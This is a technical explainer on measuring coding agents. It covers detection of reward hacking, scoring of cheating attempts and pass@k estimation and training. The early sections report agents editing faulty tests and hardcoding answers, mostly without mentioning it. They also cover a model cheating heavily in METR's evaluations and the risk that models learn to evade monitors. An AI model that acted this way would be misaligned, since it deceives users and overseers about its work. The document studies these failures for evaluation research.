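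A false-positive rate of 4.6% is high when hacking is rare. METR found 18 hacks in 789 attempts by GPT-5. With those error rates, the judge would flag 15 of the 18 hacks along with about 35 honest attempts, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. The flags are acceptable if a person reviews each one, but they are a poor basis for an automatic penalty.

### When an agent edits a faulty test

When an agent's correct solution fails a faulty test, the agent can submit the solution anyway, report the fault, or change the test so that the solution passes. Changing the test counts as reward hacking if the evaluator judges the act, but not if the evaluator judges only the outcome, because the solution is correct.

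In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents would report faults if they had a clear way to do so. Eight models attempted EvilGenie's nine faulty problems five times each under several conditions, including one where the agent had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, one where it had a written policy against reward hacking, and one where it had both.

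Gomez uses an act-based count, which treats an attempt as hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed a test file, even if its solution was correct. Across the four conditions below, agents changed test files in 95 attempts. The submitted solution was correct in 70 of these, and the change made a wrong solution pass in only 10. In the other 15, either the solution was wrong and didn't pass, or Gomez couldn't classify the attempt. An outcome-based count can include the hardcoded answers and those 10 attempts, and leave out the other 85.

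| Condition (360 attempts each) | Act-based count | Outcome-based count |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 52 (14.4%) |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 34 (9.4%) |
| Written policy | 35 (9.7%) | 15 (4.2%) |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 7 (1.9%) |

Hacking falls sharply under either definition, but the definition changes which model hacks more. With neither the tool nor the policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 25 of 45 attempts by the act-based count and GPT-5.3-Codex in 10. By the outcome-based count, Gemini hacked in 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex still in 10.

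The outcome-based count suits claims about what an agent can do, if someone checks the solutions independently of the faulty tests. The act-based count is a better guide to whether an agent will leave the tests alone, and it is safer to use as a reward. If training rewards an agent for editing tests whenever its code is correct, the agent learns to edit tests, and it will sometimes be wrong about whether the mistake is in the test or in its code. The change was mentioned in the submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 attempts, so a user would rarely have known about it.

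The study also shows why an evaluator needs more than one detection method. Its model judge was given only the final code and labeled just 2 of the 95 attempts with changed test files as hacking. The file check flagged all 95, but it couldn't have found the hardcoded answers.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reporting tool itself, because its instructions also told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests. A short ban on reward hacking in the instructions, with no tool or policy document, reduced the act-based rate only to 16.9%, so wording alone probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The experiment covered only nine problems, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Agents solved about the same share of problems with neither measure (50.6%) as with both (52.5%), so they don't seem to have used reports as an excuse to give up.

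The reports can also help people who build a score repair its tests. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault. Accuracy might fall if training rewarded reports, since an agent could then gain by reporting faults in sound tests. A reviewer would have to confirm each fault before the agent received credit.

### How the counting rule changes a score

After finding a cheating attempt, an evaluator must decide how to score it. If attempt G copied the published fix, the evaluator can count it as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. The first four columns below show how each choice affects the invented example, and the last column shows how it affects a published result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

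| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate in the example | Advantage of A | Advantage of G | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12.5% (1 of 8) | +2.65 | −0.38 | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 14.3% (1 of 7) | +2.45 | None | About 71 hours |
| Successes | 25% (2 of 8) | +1.73 | +1.73 | Over 270 hours |

METR's (2026) time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR usually counts these attempts as failures. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers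 couldn’t measure it*.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may understate its ability, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving the attempts out works only if the remaining attempts are typical, and here it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. There were few such tasks to begin with. An earlier post by METR (2026) lists only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in a suite of 228. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and even the usual rule gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

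METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. When cheating is this common, an evaluator should publish the cheating rate along with the score under each of the two extreme scoring rules. The choice of rule matters little if the two scores are close, but a single headline figure is misleading when they are as far apart as these.

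In training, leaving G out teaches the model nothing about cheating. Counting G as a failure does discourage it, but no more than F, which honestly failed by doing nothing. On a task that the agent can't solve, it then has nothing to lose by trying a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut always passes the tests, the monitor catches it with probability $d$, and a caught attempt gets a reward of $-P$. The expected reward is $(1 - d) - dP$, which is below the 0 for an honest failure only if

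$$P > \frac{1 - d}{d}$$

A monitor that catches five hacks in six needs a penalty above 0.2, and one that catches half of them needs a penalty above 1. Larger penalties also do more damage each time the monitor flags honest work, so raising the penalty alone can't make up for a weak monitor.

Any penalty also favors the hacks that the monitor misses. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions. A trainer can do the same by basing penalties on recorded actions and keeping the written reasoning as a separate check. People should also read a random sample of the passes that no detector flagged, because only those can show how much hacking goes undetected.

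## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

The agent in the invented example resolves its task in 2 of 8 attempts. A developer who is willing to run it four times on each task would want to know how often at least one of the four attempts will pass. That probability is pass@4. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

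$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts.

Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, used a similar measure called "success rate at B". Their system translated line-by-line English descriptions of programs into C++, and they reported how often it produced a correct program within B trials. It succeeded 44.7% of the time with 100 trials, compared with about 25% for its first translation alone. Chen and colleagues used the name pass@k in the Codex paper. The simplest way to measure pass@k is to generate k samples per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. Chen and colleagues found this can give noisy results, so they generated more than k samples per problem and used all of them in the estimate.

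### Counting the groups without a success

Eight attempts can form 28 different pairs. The six failed attempts form 15 of those pairs, so the other 13 contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass@2 is 13/28, or 0.46. The same count works for groups of any size. With $n$ attempts, of which $c$ passed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, so the fraction is the share of groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt failed. The table shows the formula's results for the invented example, first with the regression gate and then without it. Without the gate, attempt B also counts as a success.

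| k | Groups of k | Groups with no success (c = 2) | pass@k | Groups with no success, no gate (c = 3) | pass@k, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.93 |

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Any group of four attempts contains a success with probability pass@4, so the expected fraction of the 70 groups that contain a success is also pass@4.

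Using all 70 groups reduces the noise, though by less than 70 independent groups would, because they overlap. If $p$ is 0.25, the true pass@4 is 0.68. Checking only whether the first four attempts include a success gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.47. Splitting the eight attempts into two groups of four lowers that to 0.33, and using all 70 groups lowers it to 0.29. That is still a lot of noise for one task, but it mostly averages out over several hundred tasks.

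The formula needs at least k attempts, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no other formula can give an unbiased estimate with fewer. For example, an estimate of pass@2 from a single attempt has one value if the attempt passes and another if it fails, so its expected value is a linear function of $p$. But pass@2 equals $2p - p^2$, which no linear function matches for every $p$.

### A shortcut that underestimates pass@k

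Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate, $c/n$, for $p$ in the first formula underestimates pass@k on average. The substitution is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn more than once.

For 2 successes in 8 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass@4 of 0.68, while counting groups gives 0.79. If the true $p$ is 0.25, the shortcut is exactly right here. But the number of successes will vary if the experiment is repeated, and the shortcut's average will be only 0.61, because one success fewer lowers its estimate by 0.27 while one more raises it by only 0.16. With 20 attempts its average is 0.65, so the same agent would seem to improve just because someone ran it more often. Counting groups averages the correct 0.68 in both cases.

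Calculating the binomial coefficients directly can cause numerical trouble. Chen and colleagues used up to 200 samples and a k of up to 100, and $\binom{200}{100}$ has 59 digits. Most of the factors cancel, though, which leaves a product of small numbers:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For the invented example and k = 4, this is (1 − 4/7)(1 − 4/8) = 0.21, which again gives a pass@4 of 0.79. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k contains a success, so the program should return 1.

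For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates pass@k for each task and then averages the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that applying the formula to the average success rate generally gives a different quantity. The difference can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview had an average single-attempt success rate of 34.4% with the R2E-Gym harness. Putting that average into the first formula gives a pass@5 of 88%, but the correct estimate is 52.9%. The agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts help less than the average suggests.

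### The chance that every attempt passes

A developer who plans to use an agent's changes without checking them cares more about consistency. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that do work such as customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. The estimate counts the groups made up entirely of successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

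In the invented example, A and G form the only successful pair, so pass^2 is 1/28, or 0.04. Pass^4 is 0 because there aren't four successes. The shortcut overestimates pass^2 as 0.06.

Bjarnason and colleagues report both measures for agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and harness | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

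Agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely in consistency. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing rather than programming, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of single attempts. GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight attempts on 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none. Kimi K3 has the higher pass@2, at about 41% compared with 37% for GLM-5.2, because pass@2 always equals twice pass@1 minus pass^2 (the probability that both attempts succeed), and Kimi K3 has the lower pass^2. Kimi K3 is therefore the better choice for someone who can check two answers and keep the right one, while GLM-5.2 is better for someone who needs consistent results.

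### Choosing k, n and the temperature

The right k is the number of attempts someone would run and check. For a developer who runs an agent once per task, pass@1 is the relevant score, and a high pass@100 is little help.

The number of attempts per task, n, should be well above k. If n equals k, there is only one group of k attempts, so each task's estimate is either 0 or 1. Taking 200 samples per problem was practical for HumanEval's short functions, but a single attempt at a repository task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten attempts per task and mostly discuss pass@5.

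Repeated attempts make even pass@1 estimates more reliable. In the same study, the lowest and highest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical level of noise, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These numbers account only for randomness between runs on the same 500 tasks, so an agent that is truly better on those tasks might not be better on others.

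Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. A low temperature favors the model's best guess, while a high one makes the attempts more varied, which improves the chance that one of many will work. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, a version trained further on correct functions, they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100.

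If an evaluator picks the best temperature separately for each k, the pass@1 and pass@100 scores come from different settings of the agent, and there may be no single setting that achieves both. It's also safer to choose the temperature on tasks that don't count toward the score, because picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the agent's ability.

A low temperature isn't always best when an agent gets a single attempt. With the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0 (63.5% and 63.8%).

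Attempts at temperature 0 can still differ, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token scores highest. On one Django task, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged over a minor choice of words. One searched a single file and added the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in the study, 24.9 points, was at temperature 0.

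### Keeping the attempts independent

The estimates assume that one attempt doesn't affect another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. The evaluator should therefore restore the repository, databases and caches before each attempt, and clear any memory the agent keeps between tasks.

The 100 trials in SPoC weren't independent, because they were steps in a single search that worked through candidate programs from most to least probable and never tried the same one twice. Kulal and colleagues therefore had to measure success at each budget directly. The same applies to an agent that reads its failed attempt before trying again.

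Attempts can also be correlated because they share the same conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this shared variation makes pass^k higher than the success rate alone would predict. By the same reasoning, it makes pass@k lower than predicted.

Suppose a server that supplies software packages is down on half of evenings, and an agent succeeds 50% of the time when the server works and never when it doesn't. Its average success rate is 25%, which would give a pass@4 of 0.68 if the attempts were independent. If all four attempts are made on the same evening, the true figure is 0.47. An evaluator who makes all of a task's attempts on one evening can't detect the problem from that task's results, because the server was either up or down for all of them. Spreading each task's attempts over different times and machines makes such faults easier to notice.

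### Picking out the attempt that passed

Pass@k gives an agent credit if any of its k attempts passes a benchmark's hidden tests, even if nobody could identify that attempt without them. A developer with four different changes and no hidden tests has to choose one, and may choose wrong.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. Submitting only the sample with the highest average log-probability, a measure of how much probability the model assigned to its own text, gave a success rate of 44.5%, which is less than a fifth of the gain from always choosing a passing sample when one existed.

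Filtering programs with a few visible tests can work much better. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a set of contest problems that each include three example inputs and outputs. They generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed all three examples. On introductory problems, a single program chosen from all 1,000 passed the full tests 4.1% of the time, and one chosen from the filtered set passed 22.8% of the time. At least one of the 1,000 passed on 25.0% of these problems, so filtering achieved about 90% of the possible gain. On the hardest problems, it achieved an even larger share of the possible gain, but at least one program passed on only 3.2% of them.

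In the invented example, the developer already has the 200 regression tests. Six attempts (A, C, D, E, F and G) pass them all, but only A and G resolve the task. Choosing at random among the six therefore succeeds a third of the time, although the estimate of pass@8 is 100%.

A measurement of how well an agent will work in practice should therefore include the selection step. SPoC already did this. Its system had to submit a single program, chosen using only the public tests, and Kulal and colleagues then checked that program on hidden tests as well. Pass@k remains useful as an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

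### Counting tests as if they were attempts

In the formula, n is the number of complete attempts and c is the number of those attempts that passed every required test. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which n is instead the number of tests for a single attempt and c is the number of those tests that passed.

Two hypothetical agents each submit one program that passes 40% of its tests. A calculation that mistakenly counts tests as attempts gives a pass@5 of 0.976 to the first agent, which passes 4 of 10 tests, and 1.000 to the second, which passes 2 of 5. Neither agent has produced a working program, and their scores differ only because the number of tests differs. One attempt isn't enough to estimate pass@5.

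The error is worse in a repository with many regression tests. Attempt F in the invented example changed nothing and passed 200 of 210 tests. Treating each test as an attempt would give it a pass@2 of 0.998.

Jiang and colleagues present this error as current practice, but the only faulty implementation they show is in their own benchmark, CodeBench. They report that the error inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97, but they used simulated agents. The mathematical point still holds, and the error is easy to check for. A published pass@k should come with the number of attempts per task, and that number shouldn't depend on the size of the test suite.

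### Lucky passes at large k

If an agent has any chance of passing a task, its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Pass@k at a very large k therefore can't distinguish a task the agent solves regularly from one it passes by luck.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, found an extreme case in a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, a model with no special training on them answered every problem correctly at least once.

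One proposed metric, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At low τ, it measures breadth, or how many tasks the agent can sometimes solve, and at high τ it measures depth, or how many it solves reliably. For example, a model that solves every task half the time has more breadth but less depth than a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

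| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of attempts are correct. The weight on each τ is $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. At k = 1 every τ counts equally. At k = 8, 83% of the weight is on values of τ below 0.2, and at k = 100 nearly all of it is below 0.05. Pass@k with a large k therefore mostly measures breadth, meaning how many problems the agent can solve at least occasionally.

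Averaged over five sets of math problems, models trained with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant of it, had nearly the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). But the GRPO model solved more problems at least 20% of the time (22.7% versus 20.3%), while the GSPO model solved more at least 80% of the time (15.4% versus 12.0%). On one of the sets, the model before reinforcement learning had a higher pass@k than all the trained models at large k, but its lead disappeared when a problem had to be solved in at least 2.5% of attempts to count.

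Cover@τ needs many attempts per task. An agent that succeeds on 25% of its attempts at a task should count as covering it at τ = 0.2, but with eight attempts it has a 37% chance of getting fewer than two successes and missing the threshold.

Guessing is less of a problem in programming, because few random programs pass a good set of tests. But if the tests accept some wrong programs, more attempts give the agent more chances to submit one. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, but 2% of its attempts contain wrong code that the tests accept. Its measured pass@1 is 2%, its pass@10 is 18% and its pass@100 is 87%, although all three should be 0. The audits of SWE-bench described earlier estimate the error in single-attempt scores, so they can't be used directly to correct pass@k.

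Shortcuts have a similar effect. If the evaluator counts attempt G as a failure for copying the published fix, pass@4 in the invented example falls from 0.79 to 0.50. Reviewing passing attempts is most useful on tasks with only one or two successes, because a single wrong verdict there changes pass@k the most.

### Comparing scores with different k or different costs

Pass@k never falls as k rises, so scores are comparable only at the same k. With the R2E-Gym harness, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 had almost the same pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, 34.4% and 34.9%. Comparing DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 of 52.9% with Devstral-2's pass@1 would make DeepSWE-preview look 18 points better.

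At the same k, one agent may use far more tokens per attempt than another. The eight attempts in the invented example used an average of 287,500 tokens, so four attempts would use about 1.15 million. An agent that uses half as many tokens per attempt can make eight attempts with the same total, but comparing the two at pass@4 does not account for this. It is fairer to compare them with the same number of tokens, which is the idea behind pass@t.

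## Training an agent to succeed at least once in k attempts

Pass@k can also serve as a training reward. If users will run an agent four times on each task and keep a change that works, a trainer could aim for a high pass@4 instead of a high pass@1. The main argument for this is that ordinary training, which rewards each attempt separately, can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k.

### Higher pass@1, lower pass@256

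*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, taking up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds.

Most of these experiments were on mathematics. In one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

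| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a new problem in one attempt, but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

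For code, Yue and colleagues tested two public models. CodeR1-Zero has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 12,000 contest problems. They ran it and the model it started from on 279 LiveCodeBench problems and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short functions. They ran the larger DeepCoder-14B only on LiveCodeBench. They report the same pattern as in mathematics, but show it mostly as curves. For about 50 of the LiveCodeBench problems, they also list which ones each 7B model solved at least once. The original solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero solved 20. The original alone solved four of these problems and CodeR1-Zero alone solved one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

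Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. By contrast, in their mathematics tests, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed the original model at every k.

### When the curves really cross

Two models' pass@k curves can appear to cross by chance. The estimates of pass@64 and pass@65 come from the same attempts, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and separate error bars at each k can't show that one model starts ahead and ends behind. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) draws one confidence band around the whole curve of differences between the two models. A crossover counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

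Yang applied this test to nine public models on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as main evidence. One model passed narrowly, but none passed after a correction for testing nine models. The crossovers may still have been present, since a small loss is hard to detect with 1,000 problems.

The limit on response length also changed the result. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, and models usually write longer answers before training than after it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out on 30.6% of attempts before training and 12.2% after, and the pass@k curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but within the margin of error. At 32,000 tokens, where only 5.6% and 0.4% of attempts ran out, the crossover was statistically supported. Evaluators who compare pass@k before and after training should therefore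 report how many attempts each model failed to finish.

Some crossovers still appeared under these stricter conditions. On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original model between k = 11 and k = 63. The results did not support a loss for two 7B models. Yang also trained four versions of one small model with GRPO. All four fell behind the original at about k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. These results are all on mathematics, so the evidence that training lowers pass@k for code is still limited.

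### How training loses a rare solution

In Yang's data, training raised the average success rate on hard problems. The loss at large k came from a small minority of problems. Before training, one model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Models stopped solving 2% to 3% of the problems they could solve before training, and instead repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Giving a trained model the first part of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens, was not enough for it to solve most of these problems.

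Such a collapse barely affects pass@1 but greatly lowers pass@k when k is large. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the rate falls to 0.01%, that chance drops to 2.5%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests how this could happen. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. But updates from other tasks also change the model, and can make the rare solution even less likely before training reinforces it. Zhou proposes making eight attempts at each task with the original model. If at least one passes, the task gets the usual GRPO update. If none does, training on that task only penalizes the model for moving away from its original output. On mathematics, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary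 GRPO across three training runs.

Zhou attributes a simpler explanation, overtraining, to Yuan and colleagues. The Qwen2.5-7B run fits it well. The first 150 steps produced 82% of the eventual pass@1 gain on new problems but only 15% of the pass@256 loss. The next 300 steps mostly raised pass@1 on the training problems. Stopping early would have kept most of the benefit, and it takes fewer resources than a new reward. However, Yang notes that other researchers blame too little training, so a trainer should plot pass@k during the run rather than rely on a fixed stopping point.

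### A reward for the whole group

Changing the reward is a more direct approach. For a task with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its derivative shows how much a small improvement in $p$ is worth:

$$\frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The weight on a task is k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, because an improvement on one attempt helps only when no other attempt would have solved the task. For k = 4, the weight is 3.43 on a task the agent solves 5% of the time, 0.50 at 50%, and 0.0005 at 95%.

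Pass@K Policy Optimization, by Walder and Karkhanis, turns this into a reward that needs only the results of n attempts. A group of k of those attempts is successful if at least one of them passes. An attempt's reward is the number of successful groups it belongs to, divided by the total number of possible groups.

Each attempt belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ groups, a share of k/n. All of a correct attempt's groups are successful, so its reward is k/n. A wrong attempt's group is successful only if one of the other k − 1 members passes. The fraction of its groups where this happens is the usual estimate of pass@(k−1), calculated from the other n − 1 attempts. With $c$ correct attempts, the rewards are

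$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1 - \dfrac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right) & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Walder and Karkhanis prove that, on average, updates with these rewards follow the true gradient of pass@k.

In the invented example, n is 8 and k is 4, so there are 70 groups and each attempt belongs to 35. Attempt A passes, so it gets 35/70, or 0.50. Attempt C fails, but 25 of its 35 groups contain a passing attempt (A or G), so it gets 25/70, or 0.36. The table shows how the rewards change with the number of successes. Its last column covers a variant in which a failed attempt always gets 0.

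| Successes in 8 attempts | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Difference | Reward if correct, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Wrong attempts can earn reward too, but the model learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts. When five of eight attempts succeed, only three fail, so every group of four contains a success. Right and wrong attempts then get the same reward, and the model stops learning from the task. With an ordinary all-or-nothing reward, it would keep learning until all eight attempts passed. For pass@4, little remains to gain, because an agent that succeeds on five attempts in eight has a pass@4 of 98%.

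Walder and Karkhanis used the variant in their experiments because it is less noisy. For each group that includes an attempt, the variant credits that attempt with the group's best reward minus the best reward among the other attempts. A wrong attempt therefore gets no credit, while a correct one gets 1 for each group in which it is the only success, which for A is 20 of the 70 groups.

The variant also works with partial credit. C passes 9 of 10 target tests, so a group of C, D, E and F would score 0.9, and C would get credit for the 0.1 by which it beats D.

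Walder and Karkhanis credit a reader with finding errors in three of their published equations, two of which calculate the baselines that reduce noise. An implementation based on an earlier version of the paper could give wrong advantages. An easy way to check the code is to list all 70 groups for n = 8 and k = 4 and compare the results.

### What the group reward achieved

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models to write short Python functions from MBPP and tested them on HumanEval. The models made 16 attempts at each training task, and their reward was based on the share of tests they passed. Each row of the table shows the average of three training runs.

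| Model | k in training | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 37.7% | 42.0% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 36.8% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 36.5% | 45.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 35.8% | 44.4% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 67.4% | 67.5% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 64.9% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
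| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 64.3% | 68.5% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 63.6% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 79.3% |

Up to k = 8, each pass@k score was highest when the model had trained for that same k. Training Gemma for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised its pass@8 by 10.5 points and lowered its pass@1 by 2.0. For Llama, pass@8 rose by 5.7 points and pass@1 fell by 3.8. Rewarding Gemma for more random output, a common way to encourage variety, gave about the same pass@1 as training for k = 8 (35.9%) but a much lower pass@8 (60.1%).

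Some of the Llama figures should be read with caution. When pass@k is calculated from a single set of attempts, each extra attempt adds at most as much as the one before. In the first Llama row, the second attempt adds about 0.1 points and the next two add 1.8. The scores in that row must therefore come from different samples or different stages of training, and small differences between them mean little.

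The same trade-off appeared in mathematics. For Gemma, training for k = 8 raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. There was no trade-off on an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, which were still very hard for these models. Ordinary training stopped improving after finding a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles, while training for k = 8 found one for 84%. Gemma's pass@1 on new puzzles was 2.0% after ordinary training and 26.7% after training for k = 8.

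Walder and Karkhanis also tried annealing k, starting with a large k and reducing it during training. They trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k than an ordinarily trained model for every k above 1, and its pass@1 was no lower. They show this as curves. Their HumanEval results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama don't include an annealed run, so a trainer would have to check that annealing works for code.

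These tables stop at k = 16 and compare trained models only with each other. They don't show whether a model trained this way would still outperform its original at k = 256, where Yue and colleagues saw trained models fall behind. The new reward gives more weight to rare successes, but the model still learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score.

### Changing the advantages instead

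Another method, Pass@k Training, keeps GRPO but changes how it calculates advantages. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) developed it in three steps in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. They first divided a task's attempts into separate groups of k, gave each group the reward of its best attempt, and assigned the group's advantage to every attempt in it. Forming enough groups this way required many attempts, so they then drew groups at random from a shared pool, where one attempt could belong to several groups. With 32 attempts per task, this did about as well on pass@k as separate groups did with 128. Finally, they replaced the random draws with a formula that covers every possible group.

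In the invented example, 55 of the 70 groups contain a success. The average group reward is 0.786 and the standard deviation is 0.410. Every group containing A is successful, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.786)/0.410 = +0.52. C belongs to 25 successful groups and 10 unsuccessful ones, so its advantage is the average over those 35 groups, −0.17. The table compares these values with those from ordinary GRPO.

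| Successes in 8 attempts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4 Training, correct | Pass@4 Training, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 to 7 | +0.77 to +0.38 | −1.29 to −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

Within each row, Pass@4 Training multiplies both GRPO advantages by the same factor, which falls from 0.38 with one success to 0 with five.

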